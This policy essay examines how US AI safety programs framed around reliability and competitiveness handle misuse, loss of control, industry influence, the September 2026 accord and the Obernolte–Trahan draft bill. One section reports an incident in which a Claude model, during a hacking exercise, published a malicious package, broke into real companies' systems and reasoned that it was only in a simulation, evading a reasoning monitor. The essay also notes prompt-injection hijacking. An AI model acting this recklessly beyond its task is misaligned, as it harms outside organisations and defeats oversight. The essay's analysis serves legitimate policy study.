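Making AI more reliable can increase the danger from deliberate misuse, because attackers need dependable tools too. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI system that completes each step 90 per cent of the time will finish the attack about 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. Real attackers can retry some steps, so the difference may be smaller, but an unreliable model still slows them down and makes them easier to catch.

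Criminals and spies already use AI systems. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported for Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later attempts to use its Claude models for purposes including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

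In the ordinary sense, reliability means doing what users intend, so it does not lead a model to refuse dangerous requests when the user is an attacker. Supporters of the reliability framing could reply that a reliable model also refuses such requests reliably, which would be true if reliability meant doing what the developer or the public intends. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they distinguished the harm an agent does by failing at a legitimate task from its willingness to carry out a harmful one.

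Reliability work covers some misuse, because attackers can take over an AI agent that belongs to someone else, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. Protecting the agent from hijacking makes it more useful to its owner and also hinders these attackers. It doesn't stop an attacker who opens an account and asks for help directly.

National security is a better argument than reliability for work on misuse, because a model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon has not malfunctioned. NIST already classes the US center's cyber, chemical and biological tests as national security evaluations. An office that had only the reliability argument would find those tests harder to justify.

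### Models that take an assigned task too far

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be reliable in every way they measured and still pursue the wrong goal. The clearest recent example of a related problem is in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems.

The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address and looked for a way to pay for the phone number required to register one. When that failed, it found a free email service. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package,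 and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly.

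Some reliability measures would reward part of this behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score is higher for agents that find another way when a tool fails, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it could not pay for a phone number. Their measure of rule-breaking could catch the intrusion, but only if the testers had prohibited it in advance, and Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

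Anthropic believes these four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, which is an ordinary engineering task. But isolation does not remove the tendency to take unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took such actions. Agents often need internet access to do useful work, so developers cannot always rely on cutting it off.

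The incidents also expose a weakness in predictability. Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking agents how confident they were after each task, which works only if the answers predict the agent's behaviour well. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's tests before release had also given no indication of misbehaviour this serious.

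Anthropic found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done, so these incidents are not evidence that the models had secret aims. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that normally come with its products. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but models may behave differently on the real internet.

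A broad reliability program would study this tendency, because a user who sets a hacking exercise does not want the model to attack strangers. A narrow program might fix the internet connection and consider the problem solved.

### Losing control gradually

Better reliability may make gradual loss of control more likely. If an AI system wrongly rejects one loan application in ten, the bank will have people check its decisions. If it makes one mistake in 10,000, the checks will look like a waste of money. The bank and thousands of other organisations may each be right to drop their checks, but together they could reach a point where few people have the skill or authority to take back control of the decisions.

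Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but should not act alone. They warn that companies could use good reliability scores to justify deploying agents too early.

Some technical work could help people keep control. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends also assessing agents for "recoverability" and "governability", which roughly mean whether people can recover from an agent's mistakes and keep it under their direction. These qualities make an individual system easier to stop, but they do not determine how many decisions a society should hand over to AI. A program that measures its success by AI adoption would have little reason to address that question.

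### The AI Action Plan's case for safety research

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best example so far of the reliability framing supporting research on catastrophic risk. One section calls for investment in research on how to explain what happens inside an AI model (interpretability), keep AI systems within limits that people set (control), and protect them from attack (robustness).

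The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reproduces the argument in its annotated version of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The argument is that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they cannot easily predict what it will do. This "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so better research would help the country use AI to its full potential. Loss of control does not appear in the argument.

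The administration had heard the more direct argument in March 2025, when *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that AI systems could plausibly develop unintended goals, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. The plan included research that bears on this danger but gave a different reason for doing the research. An opinion article in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticised that section of the plan for ignoring how much harder it would be to understand more advanced AI.

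The plan was more direct about misuse. Its official outline, *America's AI Action Plan*, puts interpretability, control and robustness under "Accelerate AI Innovation", but lists biosecurity and testing models for national security risks under international diplomacy and security. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's acknowledgement that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks, including from cyberattacks. The administration therefore openly named some dangers, and used the reliability argument for research related to the one it did not name.

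The section contained no budget, so its value depended on what agencies did next. In June 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a program called AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and the US center. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's research agenda, sets out 15 challenges for university teams. The part on control has the subtitle "Ensuring Reliable Performance", but much of it would look familiar to researchers who worry about catastrophe:

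- One challenge is about models whose training gave them a goal different from the one people intended.
- Another asks for secure test environments that assume an AI agent may be untrustworthy.
- A third asks for tests that look for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures.

The agenda also aims to prepare for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Here the framing changed the public reason for the research, but the research stayed in the agenda.

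DARPA justifies government funding by saying that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This partly contradicts the competitiveness argument, since companies would probably do more of this reliability work themselves if it quickly made them more competitive. The case for a public program is strongest where the commercial benefit is weak or distant.

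The framing has also influenced the agenda. One challenge is AI systems that keep learning after they enter service, which are hard to test because they may have changed since they passed. DARPA "takes the position" that the military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A program that put catastrophic risk first might have considered whether to deploy them at all. The section on robustness covers attacks on AI systems, but not how people could use a working system to harm others.

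AI Forge is also too new to show that this approach lasts, since it has not yet been through a change of government. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call to universities. Winning teams will receive 12-month awards, according to the program's site on GovSignals, but understanding deception in AI models may take much longer. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, so it could drop the work on deception without a vote in Congress.

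### Whether a safety test measures more than capability

A program can also fail to reduce catastrophic risk by claiming credit for improvements that companies would have made anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed a way to detect this. It compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests, called benchmarks, with their scores for general knowledge and reasoning.

The comparison used correlation, which is close to 1 when two scores rise together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose four models score 40, 55, 70 and 85 on general ability, and 45, 58, 74 and 88 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is almost 1, so the benchmark adds little information beyond the general test. A company could train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety.

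*Safetywashing* found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with both general ability and the computing power used in training. It recommended that safety research focus on goals that can be separated from general AI progress.

In newer measurements of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues found that models' confidence had become more accurate and that the latest models broke fewer rules, but consistency had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Improving consistency therefore seems to require separate work.

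In *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, ranking the 18 models by accuracy on a single try gives almost the same order as the strict test, with a correlation above 0.99. This is partly automatic, because both scores come from the same answers. But Kelly and colleagues found that a company's larger models did better on the strict test than its smaller ones, with some exceptions. An office that measured its success with this exam could therefore see scores rise every year even if it contributed nothing.

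Recklessness looks easier to separate from capability. One model in Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, also attacked real systems but stopped once it recognised that they were real. Anthropic cautioned that this may have been luck, since the model usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Better evidence is that training with more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning seen in the incidents.

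The correlation test has limits. A property that improves along with capability can still save lives, and a grid operator should welcome a more reliable model whatever the cause. A property unrelated to capability, such as a model's tone of voice, may also have nothing to do with catastrophe. The test is most useful for deciding what a small public office should leave to companies.

### How much catastrophic-risk work a program can give up

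A reframed program may do less work on catastrophic risk but have a better chance of surviving. A simple formula shows when this exchange is worthwhile:

value = chance of survival × share of work on catastrophic risk × effectiveness of that work

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a program that openly argues from catastrophic risk has a 0.4 chance of surviving the next change of government and spends 0.9 of its effort on that risk. If its work is as effective as that of a program framed around reliability, we can leave effectiveness out of the comparison, and the explicit program scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

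If reframing raises a program's chance of survival to 0.7, the program does better than it would without reframing as long as it spends more than 0.36 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.51, of its effort on catastrophic risk. If reframing raises the chance only to 0.45, the program has to spend more than 0.36 ÷ 0.45, or 0.8, of its effort on that risk. The energy record gives advocates little reason to expect the larger gain.

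A better chance of survival matters more over two changes of government than over one. If the chances are the same each time and independent, the explicit program has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving both, so its value after the second change is 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144. The table shows how much of its effort a reframed program would need to spend on catastrophic risk to match the explicit one.

| Reframed program's chance of surviving each change | Share needed after one change | Share needed after two changes |
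|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Goal drift can cancel this advantage. A reframed program that starts with a share of 0.51 and loses half of it by the second change ends at about 0.26, below the 0.29 it needs.

The order in which parties take power also matters. Suppose the second government is friendly to AI safety, so an explicit program that survived the first change has a 0.9 chance of surviving the next. Its value after both changes is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. If the new government distrusts the reframed program as pro-industry and that program's chance of survival stays at 0.7, it needs a share of about 0.66 to match the explicit program. The formula omits the possibility that a friendly government reopens an explicit program its predecessor closed.

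Differences in effectiveness can change the answer. If the reframed program's safety work is half as effective, perhaps because it cannot publish its findings or repeats what companies already do, then devoting all its effort to catastrophic risk would give it a value of only 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.35. But a program that the government likes may get more money and better access to models. With twice the budget and equally effective work, it would need to devote only half as large a share of its effort to catastrophic risk.

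The share is hard to measure. By a strict count, four of AI Forge's 15 challenges (27 per cent) directly address systems that depart from what people intend. A generous count would include all ten challenges on interpretability and control (67 per cent). The reframed program in the first example needs 51 per cent, which falls between these counts, so reasonable people could read the same research agenda and disagree about whether the compromise was worth making. Records of the money and staff time spent on each challenge would be better evidence than a list of topics, if the program published them.

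## How the competitiveness argument gives AI companies influence over safety programs

The companies whose models a safety program tests also help decide how much of its work addresses catastrophic risk. If the program exists to make American AI more competitive, those companies are its main beneficiaries, and officials will naturally ask them what they need. Their answers can affect which tests the program runs and how much risk it accepts.

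### What safety earns a company

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the commercial case for safety at the White House in September 2026. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On this view, customers buy from the company they trust, so a careful company should sell more. In the national version, foreign buyers choose American AI because it is dependable. That version suits the Trump administration, whose science adviser named exporting American technology as one of three priorities in the AI Action Plan, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

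A bank whose AI agent mishandles its accounts can find out within weeks and change suppliers. But it cannot tell whether a supplier has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be that supplier's customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model by six weeks costs a company $600 million in sales and lowers the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The disaster would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. On average the delay saves the company 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million, which leaves it $400 million worse off. But the delay saves society as a whole 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion, more than three times its cost. The commercial argument supports the delay only if the company's caution also wins it at least $400 million of new business.

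Governments can give AI companies a financial reason to be cautious by changing what they buy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy blueprint, proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A company that skipped the evaluation would lose government sales.

The national competitiveness argument can also be used against safety work. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI oversight because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to risk its lead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In June he signed an order that asked companies for a month of access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Someone who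 thinks trust wins markets might prefer the longer review, while Trump thought speed mattered more, and the competitiveness argument provides no way to decide between these views.

### When safety costs time

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He said the company needed to make safety claims confidently enough that people would not be anxious.

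OpenAI gave up an October launch but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Altman said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

On the day Altman spoke, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So OpenAI shelved a model only after public failures gave customers and investors reason to worry. This fits the commercial argument, but it also suggests that the commercial reward for caution is greatest after something has gone wrong.

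In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said there had been no new incident. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company mainly lost time on its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic can probably withstand a six-week pause, but a much longer one would give its rivals time to take its customers.

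Companies could avoid that problem by slowing down together, but competition law makes agreeing to do so risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In its blueprint, OpenAI had already asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents.

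A public rule would solve this problem better than a private agreement, because companies bound by the same law can slow down without having to agree with one another. The blueprint itself says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. But a government that values a safety program mainly because it helps in a race may be reluctant to write such a rule.

### Access, staff and money

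The ethanol industry gained influence over a climate program by becoming its strongest defender, and AI companies have further advantages. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the status that officials attach to industry figures. These counts indicate which channels worry experts, but they don't measure how often companies use those channels or whether they succeed.

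Control of information matters particularly to a testing office because the companies own what it tests. In May 2026 the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These agreements are voluntary, so after embarrassing a company with a critical report, the center must still ask that company for its next model. This gives the center a reason to be gentle even if nobody threatens to withdraw.

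Companies can also know more about the rules than the public does. In August the White House and the leading developers reviewed the administration's framework for vetting new models, which the administration did not plan to publish. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A small company cannot prepare for a test it has not seen, so secret rules may help its larger rivals, even if secrecy also makes the tests harder to cheat on.

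Officials who move to companies bring contacts and knowledge of government. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded the AI company Mistral. In 2023 he warned that European rules "could kill Mistral". Later that year France opposed binding rules on general-purpose AI models, though it had proposed them itself about 18 months earlier. Kraus thinks lobbying probably contributed to the wider retreat from safety, but France also wanted a national AI industry and might have changed its mind without Cédric O.

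An American testing office needs people from industry because few others have worked on the most powerful models. OpenAI's blueprint suggests temporary government postings for experienced researchers. These would bring in expertise quickly, but a researcher on a two-year posting might have to judge a former employer they could later return to.

A company's political support can help a small office keep its budget. OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to make the center permanent and fund it properly, and the company has access to politicians that the center lacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected the center, but an office that depends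 on companies' political support has to consider what might make them withdraw it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over the public's decision about how much harm to accept from a technology. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped develop the analysis of technological risk during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, and society should decide how much harm to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

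Engineers can turn such limits into requirements for a particular machine. Under the strictest of four standard safety levels, for example, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The manufacturer has to produce evidence that its system meets the requirement. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with AI companies' promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and do not define a catastrophe.

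They argue that talk of an arms race with China has made this vagueness easier to accept. If falling behind looks like the greatest danger, a military may deploy a system without asking whether it meets the usual standard. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, for instance, was meant to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of following established safety methods, and ended with a new unit for "rapid" experimentation.

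Developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds that the developers chose, which is strong evidence that companies set their own limits. It is harder to show that national-security language weakened those limits. That would require an example of a system that faced a looser limit after the language changed, but Khlaaf and Myers West mostly show that society had never agreed on a limit for AI.

Some later events fit their argument. A 2025 NATO plan quoted by Kraus accepts some "acquisition and procedural risks" as part of adopting new technology quickly. Trump's order also asked for a shorter review than its earlier draft did, although even a month was more than any earlier presidential order had requested. But national security is also the reason the US center kept its cyber, biological and chemical tests. Appeals to national security can therefore protect or weaken safety work, depending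 on whether officials worry more about dangerous models or delays.

Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss fears about AI systems acting on their own as speculative, a view that is harder to defend after models broke into real computer systems in 2026. Their proposed remedy does not depend on that view. If elected officials set a numerical limit for each important use of AI, companies would have much less room for interpretation than words such as "safe" or "trusted" give them. A reliability program with such limits could restrain companies more than a general promise to prevent catastrophe does.

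### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models agreed to set up:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
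2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

These are sensible measures, and outside auditors could find things that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But the accord creates no new legal requirement, and some of the companies were already taking some of these measures. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

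Five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump gained a way to respond to public worry about AI without writing the regulations he had promised to avoid. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, The Straits Times reported. When asked whether AI needed guardrails, Trump said there should be "tremendous self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

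The companies avoided new rules and gained a regular forum for writing safety standards together. They also accepted some risk, because the accord says its measures might later become law, and a company that breaks a public promise gives legislators a reason to act. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

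Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risk. His objection applies even if every company signed the accord in good faith, because the accord does not compensate a company for sales lost by delaying a model or stop a rival from releasing one first.

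### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would impose legal duties on companies. It would also write the US center into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

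The draft is far more direct about catastrophe than most competitiveness proposals. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do so by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

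Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing these risks. They would also have to hire an outside auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The center would license the auditors and could refer violations to the attorney general. Developers would report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger.

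A company that broke the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, which is 73 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but about 0.7 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The largest developers might therefore treat the fine as a business expense, although a court could also order them to comply.

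Companies would gain a single set of rules in place of several state ones. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company shared with it, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. These protections would make companies more willing to disclose problems, but an official who learned of a dangerous practice this way might be unable to act on it. The draft also lets the center refer audit findings for enforcement, so lawyers could argue over which rule applies to a fact that appears in both a company's disclosures and an audit.

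The table sets out what the main parties would gain from each bargain.

| | September accord | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | No new legal duties and a part in writing standards | Uniform rules on building models, with protection for shared information |
| Federal government | A response to public worry without new regulation | Audit reports, incident reports and a better-funded center |
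| States | Nothing directly | A role in enforcing federal rules, in exchange for their own rules on development |
| People worried about catastrophe | Promised audits and board oversight | Enforceable duties and licensed auditors |

Obernolte and Trahan presented their bipartisan cooperation as a way to make the policy "built to last", a phrase quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But the section establishing the center would expire three years after the law passed, and so would the transparency duties unless Congress renewed them. If Trump signed the draft in December 2026, both would last through the January 2029 inauguration but expire in December 2029. Large developers would have to hire their first licensed auditors by December 2027, leaving time for only four or five rounds of audits. If the limit on state laws took effect immediately, companies could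 benefit from it for a year before the first audit was due.

The exchange of federal safety duties for a limit on state laws may be smaller than it looks. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws with similar core requirements, according to OpenAI's blueprint, so large companies would have to do some of the required work even without federal duties. The limit on the states would also expire after three years. By then, however, companies would have organised their work around the federal rules and could ask Congress to extend the limit without renewing the duties.

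Some industry, civil society and labour groups oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant criticism over limiting state laws. Later in June, Obernolte introduced his narrower bill on the center, with a fifth of the annual funding. Supporters can therefore try to write the center into law without first settling the dispute over state power, but that bill would leave less to enforce.

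### How acceptable risk could grow with promised benefits

The draft's definition of sufficient safety may be its least noticed concession to competitiveness. Auditors would check whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the draft defines as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each.

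Suppose a company expects its model to bring benefits worth $500 billion, and an auditor puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 100. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the company raises its forecast of benefits to $2 trillion, the model could pass with a chance of disaster of almost 1 in 5. The developer is better placed than anyone else to produce an optimistic forecast, and the benefits may go to different people from those a disaster would harm.

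Weighing benefits against risks can be reasonable. Society accepts some deaths from cars and medicines because both are useful, and a rule that ignored benefits could ban a model that would save many lives. The draft also lets the commerce secretary set thresholds by regulation for at least the first three years. A fixed upper limit on risk, as Starr proposed for nuclear power, would stop large promised profits from justifying a large chance of disaster.

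### What company support is worth

Defenders of a close relationship with industry make the good practical argument that a testing office cannot evaluate a model it cannot use, and that companies often know about new dangers before the government does. But access does not have to depend on voluntary cooperation. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require large developers to give auditors access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.

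OpenAI has also asked for more testing than the law now requires. Its blueprint proposes that the most powerful models undergo mandatory evaluation by the center before public release, once the center has the staff. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded. A company interested only in a friendly government partner would have little reason to propose this, since a bad result could hurt its sales.

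The blueprint does protect companies' release dates, though. The center could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the center missed the deadline. If the center had time to evaluate ten models and companies submitted fifteen, five could be released untested. The deadline rule would keep a slow or hostile agency from holding back useful products indefinitely, but it would also let a future government weaken the testing just by underfunding the center.

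Industry support may still be keeping the center open, and the center can do more with some company influence than it could if it closed. But recent events suggest that this support has limits. Trump's order passed over the center, yet on 2 June 2026, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, the company described the order as an important step, and Anthropic did much the same, according to Fortune (2026). Companies evidently want a competent partner in government, but they can accept one other than the center.

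### Keeping the testers independent

A legal duty to publish would help most if the center is reluctant to offend companies, because staff could say they had no choice. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would create a partial duty. Companies would have to publish the results of their own risk assessments, with deletions for trade secrets and security, and the center would have to publish regular summaries of what auditors found across the industry. But the full audits would go to the center, not the public, and the summaries might not name the companies that failed. A short public verdict on each company, without the technical details, would be more useful to customers and legislators.

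A tester can take money from companies without becoming dependent on them. The draft would let the center charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to cover its costs, and spend the fees without waiting for Congress. The fees would be compulsory, so a company could not withhold them after a bad report. Voluntary contributions would give companies much more control. A hostile Congress also could not end the fee income just by leaving the center out of a budget.

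The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses another weakness, that companies usually choose their own auditors. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to companies. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer that can replace it. A harsh report would put that income at risk. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors instead, the developer could not reward a mild report with another contract. The Obernolte–Trahan draft requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry but still lets each developer hire its own.

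The proposed fee is optional, however, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or the government insisted on an audit. The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. The federation wants outside auditors to do the technical work partly because, it warns, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which firms it accredited.

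An independent auditor also has to apply whatever standard the law sets. If that standard lets a company offset a risk of catastrophe with a forecast of enormous benefits, even an honest auditor may have to approve a dangerous model.
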